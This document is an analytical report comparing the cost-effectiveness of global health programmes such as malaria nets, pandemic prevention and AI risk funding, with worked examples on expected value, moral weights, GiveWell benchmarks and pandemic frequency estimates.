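# Comparing the cost-effectiveness of pandemic prevention, global health and AI risk reduction across worldviews

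## The three causes and the arithmetic of comparing them

Effective altruism is a research field and a social movement whose members look for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or work. MacAskill, in *Effective Altruism*, calls it a project rather than a set of moral commitments. People in the project use evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then act on the answer. Because money is limited, they need cause prioritisation, which means ranking whole problems, such as malaria or pandemics, by how much good extra resources would do. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction for newcomers, people in the movement typically look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. Its examples include basic medicine in poor countries, pandemic prevention and the safety of advanced AI.

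### What the money buys

Global health donors can buy goods and services with known prices. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, lists its most highly rated programmes in *Our Top Charities* (2025). An insecticide-treated net costs about $6 to provide, preventive malaria medicine about $7 per child protected, and a year of vitamin A supplements about $2. In northern Nigeria, a charity pays parents small sums to bring babies in for routine vaccines, at a cost of about $146 per infant vaccinated. A single grant announced by Coefficient Giving, a large funder inspired by effective altruism, will buy about 90 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

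Pandemic prevention is more of a mixture. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) asks for work on stockpiles of protective masks, on air filters and disinfectant vapours for indoor air, and on DNA synthesis screening, in which firms that make DNA to order check that a customer isn't buying pieces of a dangerous pathogen. It also lists disease surveillance by genetic sequencing and vaccine-like platforms that scientists could quickly adapt to a new germ, but these are outside the funder's core priorities. The funder has paid for some of this work before, under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy. Its grants list, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, includes $3.43 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a surveillance project, and $754,525 for a South African study of far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light for disinfecting the air in occupied rooms.

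Money for AI risk mostly pays for people's time. It supports technical research on making AI systems safe, tests of what those systems can do in the wrong hands, and policy work. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance covers law, international coordination and strategic analysis, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. EA Funds is starting a fund for this area. Unlike funders of bed net distributions, it expects most of its early-stage grants to yield modest returns or none and the occasional large success to make up for the rest.

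The line between pandemic prevention and AI risk reduction depends partly on how funders classify their grants. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team funds tests of whether AI models could help someone build a biological weapon, but these tests could just as well count as AI safety work.

All three budgets are growing fast. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) puts its grants at $418 million in 2025 and forecasts that they will approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and a path to more than $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million, and then to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

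### Good done per dollar

Cost-effectiveness is the good done per dollar. The *average* figure divides all the good done by all the money spent so far, while the *marginal* figure is the good the next dollar would do. The two can differ greatly. Cotton-Barratt (2016) gives the example of mass vaccination, which was probably the most cost-effective option in global health about fifteen or twenty years before his talk. The Gates Foundation then funded much of it, so the best opportunities left for other donors were less cost-effective. Vaccination's average cost-effectiveness can stay very high long after the cheapest opportunities have been funded.

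He draws a related distinction between absolute and marginal priority. Climate change may deserve a great deal of the world's money and still be a poor choice for an additional donation, because it already receives so much. A donor choosing between causes needs to know their marginal priority.

Health economists often measure a health programme's benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual measure is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of averting 1,000 DALYs has an expected value of 100 DALYs averted.

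A global catastrophic risk threatens harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity recovers. Existential risks are a narrower category that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of all people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if humanity never recovered. One grant changes the probability of such events very little, so it helps to measure the change in basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point.

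### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The movement's best-known tool splits good done per dollar into three factors. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a formula that gives the middle factor a mathematical meaning, and his later talk sets out the full product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

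The first bracket is scale, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

In a hypothetical example, a disease causes 10 million DALYs a year, so solving 1% of the problem averts 100,000. The world spends $100 million a year on it, and each 1% rise in spending solves a further 0.1% of the problem. An extra dollar raises spending by 0.000001%. Multiplying 100,000 by 0.1 by 0.000001 gives 0.01 DALYs averted per dollar, or $100 per DALY.

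Cotton-Barratt admits that the split is mathematically trivial but argues that each piece is easier to interpret and measure than the whole. That seems right, though the pieces need to be handled carefully.

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, defines tractability in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. Returns fall over an increase that large. If they fall logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, the first dollar does twice as much good as the last and about 1.4 times as much as the average one.

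A problem's neglectedness depends on how broadly the analyst defines it. 80,000 Hours puts global health spending at about $300 billion a year, so an extra $600 million from GiveWell would raise it by 0.2% and barely change the neglectedness factor. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments, by contrast, are on course to grow about sixfold in two years. If no one else were spending on AI safety, this growth would cut the neglectedness factor to about a sixth. But "global health" is a very broad problem and "AI safety" a narrow one, and 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better. For example, "malaria" would look more pressing than "global health" simply because it is defined more narrowly.

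Neglect can also be weak evidence that more funding would do much good. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that this is so where other funders are well informed, fairly rational and hold similar values to the donor, since they may have left the area alone for good reason. Neglect is stronger evidence where a donor cares about something that others mostly ignore.

In 2016, these factors led 80,000 Hours to rate AI risk more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, given its baseline assumptions (*80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*). Its scores suggest that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, but it says it doesn't believe the true differences are that large.

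### The same sum for a risk

With a catastrophe that may never happen, analysts usually write the product in a shorter form:

value per dollar = reduction in probability per dollar × value of what would be lost

This shorter formula is equivalent to the three-factor product. "Solving the problem" here means removing the whole risk, which is worth its probability times the loss. Tractability and neglectedness together give the share of the risk that one dollar removes. Multiplying that share by the probability gives the reduction in probability per dollar, so the product simplifies to that reduction times the loss.

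This form lets us compare a health programme and a risk programme in the same unit. In this example, each receives $100 million. The health programme averts one death per $5,000, a round number within GiveWell's range for its top charities, and each death averted saves 50 healthy years. It therefore averts 20,000 deaths and 1 million DALYs, at $100 per DALY.

The risk programme aims to prevent a pandemic that would kill 800 million people, each of whom would lose 40 healthy years, for a total loss of 32 billion DALYs. If the money lowers the chance of this pandemic over the next decade by one basis point, or 0.0001, it would avert an expected 3.2 million DALYs at $31 each, making the programme about three times as cost-effective.

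The comparison depends on the assumption that $100 million reduces the risk by one basis point. The two programmes are equally cost-effective at a reduction of about 0.31 basis points. If $100 million buys only a tenth of a basis point, the risk programme averts 320,000 DALYs at $313 each, and the health programme is three times as cost-effective. Trials can show whether nets save children, but they can't distinguish a one-basis-point reduction in risk from one a tenth that size.

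### Where the worldview comes in

So far the example counts only the people the pandemic would kill. If one such pandemic in a hundred caused extinction, and humanity would otherwise have lasted another 10,000 years at eight billion people, extinction would forgo 80 trillion years of life. A 1% chance of that adds an expected loss of 800 billion years, twenty-five times the original loss. With this included, even the reduction of a tenth of a basis point averts 8.3 million DALYs at $12 each, and the risk programme is again far more cost-effective.

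That result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the absence of future generations is in itself a loss. On a person-affecting view it is not, because an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for particular people, and the 800 billion DALYs are no longer counted. The second is that the future lasts 10,000 years. If it lasts 100 years instead, the addition shrinks to 8 billion DALYs and health ranks first again.

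A third assumption concerns *risk*. At a tenth of a basis point, this $100 million has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the pandemic. Expected value treats that small chance as equal to a certain benefit with the same average. A donor who particularly wants to avoid having achieved nothing will value the small chance less.

The third cause is how to treat *weak evidence*. The health figure is based on trials and monitoring, while the probability figure is someone's judgement. A sceptic might suppose that such judgements are ten times too high, which would raise the cost from $12 to $120 per DALY and make health slightly more cost-effective again.

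| Use of $100 million | Expected DALYs averted | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|---|
| Health programme | 1,000,000 | $100 |
| Risk programme, 1 basis point, pandemic deaths only | 3,200,000 | $31 |
| Risk programme, 0.1 basis points, pandemic deaths only | 320,000 | $313 |
| Risk programme, 0.1 basis points, future generations added | 8,320,000 | $12 |
| The same, with the reduction cut tenfold for weak evidence | 832,000 | $120 |

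A worldview is a set of such assumptions (moral values, empirical beliefs and attitudes to risk) that together yield a ranking of causes. In *Worldview Diversification*, the funder Coefficient Giving names four worldviews that guide its grants and says that differences in moral weights can completely overturn a ranking. In its example, work against factory farming could look vastly more cost-effective than global health if farm animals' suffering matters even a little, but looks worthless if it doesn't matter at all. Most people aren't certain of any one worldview, so they hold a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, in each. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a model for comparing causes in which users set credences that add up to 1.

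The rate used to convert between causes can depend on a worldview. In 80,000 Hours' table for judging scale, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.01% is equivalent to saving 10 million QALYs each year (a QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is roughly a DALY averted). At that rate, removing a 100% risk of extinction would equal 100 billion healthy years every year. That is about twelve times as many as eight billion people can live in a year, so nobody who counted only the present population would choose that rate. 80,000 Hours calls the trade-offs extremely uncertain and very sensitive to worldview, and says that its yardsticks are not fully up to date with its own thinking.

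### Splitting first, comparing later

Most of the movement avoids doing this sum for individual programmes by first dividing the money between causes, then looking for the best options within each. Rethink Priorities estimates that 98% of effective altruism's prioritisation effort in 2025 went on this approach and about 2% on comparing specific programmes across causes.

There is a decent case for comparing within causes, because most of the awkward assumptions cancel. Bed nets and vitamin A both save young children, so a donor can compare them without taking a view on the far future. Comparing across causes requires cost estimates within each cause, conversion rates between them and some way of handling moral uncertainty. Rethink Priorities grants the difficulty but attributes the imbalance partly to accidents of what research was available and which cities and academic circles the early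 members lived in.

Its main objection is that donors fund particular programmes, not causes such as "global health" or "biosecurity". Programmes within a cause differ enormously in cost-effectiveness, in the chance of achieving nothing and in how soon the benefits arrive. A mediocre project can attract money because of its cause's reputation, and a split based on past averages becomes outdated as donors fully fund the cheapest opportunities. Rethink Priorities has a stake in this argument, since it runs a fund that divides donations across causes and relies on donations for the underlying research. Still, the point about averages follows from diminishing returns, and it matters more when budgets double in a year.

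Splitting the budget between causes first does not avoid the comparison either. Suppose a funder is content with a split in which its last $100 million for health averts 1 million DALYs and its last $100 million for pandemics reduces risk by a tenth of a basis point. It implicitly values a one-basis-point reduction in risk as much as averting 10 million DALYs.

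## What it costs to save a life in global health

The health programme in the earlier example averted one death per $5,000. GiveWell calculates figures like this by multiplying several estimates, some from randomised trials and others closer to educated guesses. Insecticide-treated nets are a good example because researchers have studied them closely and GiveWell's largest grant ever, made in August 2026, was for nets.

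### From a net to a death averted

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (December 2025) gives the fullest recent worked example of what it costs to save a life. It covers a $96 million grant from December 2024. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) buys mosquito nets, and national malaria programmes distribute them in mass campaigns.

Delivering a net under this grant costs between $3.85 and $4.89. Protecting a young child costs several times as much, because households leave some nets unused and most people who sleep under the others are older. In GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), the sum for Uganda starts from a $4.25 net. It assumes that households use 63% of nets, that 1.8 people sleep under each of these, and that 17% of the sleepers are under five. Dividing $4.25 by the product of those three numbers gives about $22 per young child. The Nigerian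 figure in the newer model is $20.20, and $1 million then goes through these steps:

| Step | Estimate for Nigeria | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $20.20 | 49,500 children |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | 38,500 extra children |
| Years of protection per net | 1.2 | 46,200 child-years |
| Yearly risk of dying from malaria | 0.68% | 314 expected deaths |
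| Reduction in malaria deaths | 55% | about 170 deaths averted |

That works out at $5,875 per young child saved. GiveWell's final cost per life saved is lower, at about $4,300, apparently because it includes older children and adults. The model's benefit shares imply roughly 108 more deaths averted in those older groups, which lowers the cost to $3,600. Deductions of 4% for factors specific to the charity and 15% for displaced funding then raise it to about $4,400, close to the published figure.

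GiveWell deducts the 15% because its money may replace money that another funder would have spent on the same nets, which it calls "funging." It puts the chance of this at 20% in Nigeria. The deduction is smaller than 20% because the other funder would spend the freed money on something else that does some good. Even without the grant, most of these Nigerian families would eventually get new nets. The grant shortens the gap between campaigns from roughly 48–55 months to 40, so it mainly pays for replacing worn-out nets sooner.

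The newest figures come from GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, published in August 2026. GiveWell expects this grant to avert about 67,000 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), or one per $4,100. Malaria kills 0.88% of young children there each year, a higher rate than in Nigeria, but half of the 92 million nets would have been distributed without the grant. The $4,100 figure also slightly understates the full cost because it omits other funders' spending. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, the grant covers only about 30% of distribution costs, which leaves others, mainly the Global Fund, to pay roughly $140 million.

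### How good is the evidence on nets?

The mortality effect comes from a 2018 review by Pryce and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They combined 23 randomised trials and found that distributing nets cut malaria cases by 45% and also reduced child deaths from all causes. But only five of the trials measured deaths. GiveWell derives its main estimate from trials that counted malaria cases, so it has to assume that deaths fall about as much as cases do.

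Only about 70% of people in the trials slept under the nets, so the effect on a child who uses one should be larger than 45%. GiveWell estimates a 68% reduction in malaria deaths with full effective coverage, and uses 55% for Nigeria. In its 2023 model, GiveWell also assumed that for every death officially attributed to malaria, malaria contributed to another 0.75 deaths recorded under other causes. Some evidence supports this, since malaria control often reduces deaths by more than malaria alone would explain. But the assumption accounts for 43% of the deaths that nets can prevent in the model, and GiveWell calls it a highly uncertain best guess.

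Critics have good reason to worry about the age of these trials. The results of one mortality trial came out in 2003, and the trials used an older type of net that needed regular re-treatment with insecticide. Mosquitoes have since become much more resistant to pyrethroids, the main insecticides used on nets. Some trial staff also visited homes to encourage people to use and look after their nets, which a national campaign can't do as thoroughly.

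GiveWell adjusts for each difference. It assumes that usage is 10% lower today than in the trials and that insecticide resistance makes nets 5–30% less effective, depending on the place and the type of net. Campaigns usually take place every three years, but GiveWell counts only 1.2 to 2 years of protection at the level seen in the trials. The DRC survey data support counting less than the full three years. GiveWell found that more than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a campaign, about half did two years later, and only about 20% did after three years.

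New evidence on deaths would be a better reply, and GiveWell has tried to produce some. Campaigns reached the DRC's provinces at different times, so GiveWell could compare children born shortly after a campaign with those born just before one. In rural areas with high transmission, child mortality was 16% lower among those born after. This is close to the fall of at most about 14% that GiveWell's model implied. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so the data are consistent with no effect. Pooling all the groups born after campaigns gives stronger evidence (p = 0.021). In a podcast recorded in April 2026, GiveWell had put the reduction at around a quarter, so the estimate has already changed. The new evidence usefully supports the old trials but doesn't replace them.

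### Weighing lives against income

Nets also seem to raise incomes, because children who avoid malaria may earn more as adults. GiveWell combines this benefit with the lives saved by using *moral weights*, the units of value it assigns to different outcomes. GiveWell (2025) sets the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1. Preventing a death is worth 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. Preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability is worth 2.3. For malaria deaths, GiveWell uses averages of 116 for a child under five and 73 for anyone older.

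Until 2019, these numbers came mainly from GiveWell's own staff, who put a child's life at 48 and an adult's at 85. GiveWell then paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Respondents placed more value than the staff had on averting deaths relative to raising incomes, and they valued young children's lives above adults'. GiveWell raised both values to 100 and based the finer differences by age on a 2020 survey of about 70 of its largest donors.

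Asking the people affected seems better than asking the staff of a charity evaluator, but the answers were hard to use. According to GiveWell's *IDinsight*, about 38% of respondents always chose to avert child deaths, even when the alternative was $10 million in extra consumption. Taken literally, these answers imply that a life has no finite price, so the average depends heavily on how the analyst treats them. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* also raises the concern that people may act differently when the choice is real. GiveWell commissioned new studies in 2025. It says in *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* that it isn't satisfied with the weights and that some of its staff hold very different ones.

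### What "15 times cash" means

GiveWell compares programmes by expressing the cost-effectiveness of each as a multiple of a benchmark. GiveWell (2026) defines the benchmark as the good done by giving money to someone who lives on $2.15 a day, counting only the recipient's extra consumption. A dollar given this way produces about 0.003 units of value.

In the Nigerian example, the 170 young lives saved per $1 million, at 116 units each, come to about 19,700 units, which GiveWell rates at six times the benchmark, or 6x. Young lives account for half of the modelled benefits, older lives for 20% and later income for 30%, so the total is about 12x. GiveWell then adds 53% for benefits and downsides outside the main calculation and makes the two deductions described above, which gives 15x.

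GiveWell's benchmark used to be the unconditional cash transfers of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to very poor households. GiveDirectly (2024) reports that GiveWell raised its rating of the programme three- to fourfold because of new estimates of the effects on local economies, consumption and child mortality. Updating the benchmark to match would have meant dividing every other programme's multiple by three or four. In November 2025, GiveWell instead stopped using GiveDirectly as its benchmark and kept the old value, so that earlier and later estimates remain comparable.

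This was a sensible choice, but it makes the multiples easy to misread. A net campaign rated at 15x is now only about four or five times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's actual programme.

GiveWell also sets a minimum multiple for its grants, which it calls its bar. The bar was 8x in November 2025 and has been 6x since May 2026. If a programme at 6x had the same mix of benefits as the Nigerian nets, it would save a life for about $10,800. The last dollar GiveWell spends may do less than half as much good as a dollar spent on a good net campaign, which saves a life for $4,000 to $5,000.

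### From lives to DALYs

Converting $4,300 per life into a cost per DALY requires deciding how many healthy years a death takes away. One way is to count the healthy years the person would otherwise have lived. If each young child in the Nigerian example would have lived another 60 healthy years and each older person another 40, averting a death saves 52 years on average, at about $82 per DALY.

GiveWell's weights give a slightly higher cost of $100 per healthy year. The average death in this example has a weight of 99 and a healthy year has a weight of 2.3, so preventing the death counts as 43 healthy years. The cost is higher because GiveWell gives young children's deaths less weight relative to the years of life lost.

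The table below repeats the calculation with different weights. Every row uses the same nets, lives saved and cost of $4,300 per life, and the weight of a healthy year stays at 2.3.

| Moral weights | Child under five / older person | Multiple of benchmark | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's net model | 116 / 73 | 15x | $100 |
| Staff weights, early 2019 | 48 / 85 | 11x | $160 |
| After the 2019 survey | 100 / 100 | 15x | $100 |
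| Net model, with extra consumption worth twice as much | 116 / 73 | 10x | $100 |

The old staff weights raise the cost per DALY by about 60%. Doubling the value of consumption does not change the cost per DALY but cuts the multiple by a third, because it makes the benchmark more valuable. GiveWell expects such a change would lead it to fund more programmes that raise incomes and fewer that save lives. These differences matter to a health funder, but they are much smaller than those from adding future generations in the earlier example.

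### Coefficient Giving's bar for health grants

Coefficient Giving uses a different unit, the value of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the organization's bar for grants had fallen from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. Each dollar must now do about 1,000 times as much good as giving one dollar to such a person. A health grant meets that bar if it saves a year of healthy life for at most about $100.

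Coefficient Giving sets this bar so that the last dollar it spends this year does as much good as the last dollar it spends later. It now expects much more health funding in future, from Good Ventures, its main backer, and from others. Future dollars will have to go to weaker opportunities, so it makes sense to fund somewhat weaker ones today. A secondary reason is that advanced AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for this kind of giving. Coefficient Giving admits that the expected money depends on very volatile assets and may never arrive.

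Coefficient Giving also tries to keep its cost-effectiveness bar level with GiveWell's, because if the two differed, it could do more good by moving money from one to the other. This requires an exchange rate between the two organisations' estimates, which *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) explains. Researchers from both organisations scored samples of each other's grants. They agreed closely on GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving's staff rated their own, many of them for policy work and research, about three times as highly as GiveWell's staff did. Coefficient Giving gave both views equal weight and chose an adjustment of 1.6. It also gives health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does.

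At that rate, 1,000x is roughly 4.5x in GiveWell's units. As a rough check, at 0.003 units per dollar, a programme at 4.5x produces the equivalent of a healthy year for about $170. Dividing by 1.6 gives $106, close to Coefficient Giving's $100. The same programme can therefore cost $170 or about $100 per healthy year, depending on whose method the analyst uses. If two experienced teams differ threefold on health policy grants, much wider disagreement about AI grants would be unsurprising.

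### After the aid cuts of 2025

The Nigerian estimate predates US funding cuts to the country's aid agency, USAID, and to the President's Malaria Initiative, one of the main funders of net campaigns. In 2025, GiveWell made nearly $50 million in grants in direct response to the cuts (GiveWell, 2025). In September 2026, it still listed gaps in family planning, HIV treatment and malaria prevention (GiveWell, 2026). It has also warned of large reductions in malaria funding from the President's Malaria Initiative and the Global Fund.

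Cuts like these make some grants look more cost-effective, because a donor is less likely to be paying for nets that another funder would have bought. If the 15% deduction for displaced funding disappeared, the cost per life saved in Nigeria would fall from $4,300 to about $3,700.

Coefficient Giving (2026) says 10 of the DRC's 26 provinces would have had no funding for the next round of campaigns. GiveWell expects about 16 would have gone without a mass campaign. The cuts account for only part of this funding gap, since the Global Fund gives no country more than 10% of its malaria money.

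Yet the last dollar GiveWell directs is now estimated to do less good. Needs have grown, but GiveWell's budget has grown faster than its supply of exceptionally cheap opportunities, so it lowered its cost-effectiveness bar from 8x to 6x. On the earlier assumption about benefits, this raises the cost of saving a life at the margin from about $8,100 to $10,800.

### One number, many guesses

GiveWell publishes ranges as well as single figures like $4,300, which are often criticised for hiding uncertainty. The ranges come from its researchers' own judgement and are meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true value. For Nigeria, the range for malaria deaths among young children is 0.34% to 1.02% a year, which alone moves the cost-effectiveness estimate between 7x and 22x. The range for how long a net protects is 0.8 to 1.5 years, which moves the estimate between 10x and 19x.

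But GiveWell varies these inputs one at a time, and both can be wrong at once. Before adjustments, $1 million averts about 58 young children's deaths at $17,000 each if both inputs take their low values, and about 324 at $3,100 each if both take their high values. If the two errors are independent, there is a one in sixteen chance that both inputs are at or below their low values. The chance of averting only about 58 deaths or fewer is higher than that, because one very low input can reduce the total as much as two fairly low ones. The same reasoning applies to the high values.

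The death rate is the most worrying input, because many malaria deaths never enter reliable records. GiveWell once relied almost entirely on one international model, the Global Burden of Disease. A "red team" assigned to look for mistakes found that other sources sometimes differed greatly from it. Adding those sources raised the estimate by 72% for Chad and 14% for Nigeria. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) covers another mistake, the failure to allow for people who get nets or medicines elsewhere. In 2023 GiveWell assumed that 5–10% of people would have nets without a campaign, while the later model for Nigeria uses 22%.

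GiveWell warns against taking its estimates literally and calls them extremely rough. It uses them to spot large differences between programmes, and considers factors such as a charity's track record when two programmes score about the same. It also adjusts its local death rates at least halfway towards the national average, a simple case of shrinking an uncertain estimate towards a prior. It has begun to publish reviews of past grants, after admitting that it had focused too little on checking its predictions.

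Estimates of the cost to save a life here vary about fivefold. A donor can narrow that range by measuring death rates and bed net use, which wasn't an option for the pandemic programme in the earlier example.

### What the model leaves out

The model already includes one long-run effect. GiveWell estimates that each case of childhood malaria averted raises adult income by 0.6% for 40 years. The evidence comes from two studies of past campaigns against malaria in the Americas and India. In 2023 GiveWell cut the studies' combined estimate by 70% because it doubted the quality of the evidence, and it is still concerned that such speculative effects make up so much of the total. Without these effects, the estimate for the Nigerian nets would drop from 15x to about 10x, which is still well above the bar.

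Grief is harder to account for. A doctor who commented on GiveWell's post about moral weights argued that parents may mourn a child for many years and that this suffering should count. GiveWell replied that it doesn't model grief separately, but that people may have had it in mind when answering the survey. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) proposes measuring everything by its effect on people's wellbeing, and counts bereavement as a separate effect. When GiveWell tried a wellbeing measure in 2023, it still rated its top charities above StrongMinds, a charity that provides psychotherapy.

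The modelled benefits don't extend beyond the lifetimes of the people protected, so they exclude any effect on economic growth over centuries. GiveWell does discount later benefits for the chance that fundamental changes will make a programme ineffective. An AI catastrophe that cut short the lives of the children saved would be an extreme example of such a change.

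## Estimating the return on pandemic prevention

The figure in the opening example, a one-basis-point cut in the chance of a pandemic for $100 million, was an assumption. Analysts who want a defensible figure usually estimate how many people pandemics kill per year on average, what share of those deaths a measure would prevent, and what the measure would cost. For bed nets, the second estimate comes from trials and the third from known prices, but pandemic prevention mostly has neither. Even the first estimate is hard, because nearly all pandemic deaths occur in a few years.

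### How often large epidemics happen

Estimates usually start from the historical record. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles data on 476 epidemics since 1600 and measures each one's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population at the time. The 1918 flu killed 5.7 people per thousand per year, and COVID-19 killed about 0.33.

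The number of new epidemics per year has varied ninefold over the centuries, so a plain average would mislead. Marani and colleagues therefore estimated severity and frequency separately. They took the distribution of severities from the epidemics of 1600 to 1945, leaving out any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, and found that one curve fits them over almost four orders of magnitude. For the current rate of new epidemics, they used only data from 2000 to 2019. This let them use the long record to estimate the odds of disasters too rare to appear in twenty years, without assuming that epidemics still arrive at the rate of earlier centuries. The method does assume that antibiotics, hospitals and air travel have not changed the ratio of large epidemics to small ones.

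On these figures, a pandemic as intense as the 1918 flu comes once every 400 years and one like COVID-19 once every 59. The 95% interval around the first figure, 332 to 489 years, is misleadingly narrow because it allows for errors in the historical death counts but not for the possibility that the curve is wrong.

*Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) also revised the 2021 figures. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) used the corrected data in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* and estimated that a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 occurs once in 105 years. Their formula gives about once in 790 years for one as severe as the 1918 flu. Using the 2021 figures would overstate the frequency of large pandemics, and so the return on preventing them, by a factor of nearly two.

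Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the world can expect to lose $712 billion a year to pandemics. Deaths, valued at $1.3 million each, make up 73% of this, and the rest is lost economic output and schooling. In earlier slides, *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (2022), the team had estimated $800 billion.

A loss in dollars can't be compared directly with a cost per DALY, but it is easy to convert into expected deaths. The $519 billion annual loss from deaths includes an adjustment for rising incomes that increases it by two-thirds. Removing that adjustment and dividing by $1.3 million per death gives about 240,000 expected deaths a year.

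### Why the tail decides

The estimated return on pandemic prevention depends heavily on the largest pandemic the analyst considers. Epidemic severity follows a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size x is proportional to x^(−a). Marani and colleagues found an exponent a of 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about five times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about twice as many expected deaths as the previous one, and the total keeps growing as the analyst raises the maximum size.

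Suppose the smallest epidemic kills m people and the largest possible one kills M, with anything bigger counted as M. For an exponent below 1, the average toll is:

average deaths = (m^a × M^(1−a) − a × m) ÷ (1 − a)

When M is much larger than m, the second term barely matters and the average grows in proportion to M^(1−a). If a were above 1, the average would approach a limit as M increased, and the choice of maximum would matter less and less.

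With a minimum of 10,000 deaths and an exponent of 0.71, m^0.71 is 692. (Strictly, the exponent describes intensity, not total deaths, but the arithmetic is the same.) If the largest possible epidemic kills 100 million people, M^0.29 is 209 and the average epidemic kills about 474,000. If it kills 8 billion, roughly everyone alive, M^0.29 is 745 and the average is about 1.75 million. The higher maximum raises the average by a factor of 3.7, even though only about one epidemic in 690 kills more than 100 million people. The median epidemic kills about 26,500 people in both cases, so better data on ordinary outbreaks would do little to show which maximum is right.

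Glennerster and colleagues also had to choose a maximum intensity. They set it at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, which corresponds to the highest scholarly estimate for the 1918 flu, 100 million deaths. Halving this cap lowers the expected annual loss from $712 billion to $494 billion, and doubling it raises the loss to $836 billion. If the only cap is human extinction, the loss is $1,486 billion, and almost all of the increase comes from deaths.

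Their cap is conservative, as they say, but it excludes the disasters that worry many biosecurity funders most. In an earlier conference abstract with the same title as their article, Marani and colleagues instead extended the curve until it gave a pandemic that kills most of humanity at least once every 12,000 years. Four billion deaths every 12,000 years would average 333,000 a year, more than the whole capped estimate. But this extrapolates far beyond the data, in which the worst pandemic killed around 2% of the world's population. A disease that killed most people would have to reach remote communities, overcome rare genetic resistance and outlast every countermeasure, so the same curve may not hold.

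### The share prevented and the price

For the other two steps, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used World Bank estimates. The Bank had estimated that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year over five years would bring all human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards, and that this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended the programme to a century, assuming cheaper maintenance and occasional upgrades, and put the total cost at $250 billion, or $2.5 billion a year.

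The table below gives a first estimate, based on the assumptions that the programme prevents 20% of pandemic deaths and that each death means the loss of about 42 healthy years.

| Basis for expected deaths | Deaths per year | Cost per death averted | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent arrival rate, severity capped at the 1918 level | 240,000 | $52,000 | $1,200 |
| Recent arrival rate, no cap short of extinction | 590,000 | $21,000 | $500 |
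| Average death rate since 1500, applied to today's population | 1.6 million | $7,800 | $180 |

The last row is the hardest to defend because it uses centuries without antibiotics to predict the next one. The first row is also weak, since it relies on two decades when epidemics were unusually infrequent, and Glennerster and colleagues expect climate change to make them more frequent. In all three rows, pandemic prevention is less cost-effective than a good bednet campaign, which costs about $100 per DALY.

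A rough calculation that has circulated among effective altruists compares pandemic prevention with global health. It puts the long-run average burden of pandemics at 68.2 million DALYs a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures imply that each $1 billion a year removes 8% of this burden, while a 2022 paper by Bernstein and colleagues, on stopping animal viruses from spreading to people, suggests about 1.5%. Applying the geometric mean of the two, 3.46%, to the burden gives 0.00236 DALYs averted per dollar, or $424 per DALY. GiveWell's top charities avert 0.00994 DALYs per dollar, so by this estimate they are about 4.2 times as cost-effective as pandemic prevention.

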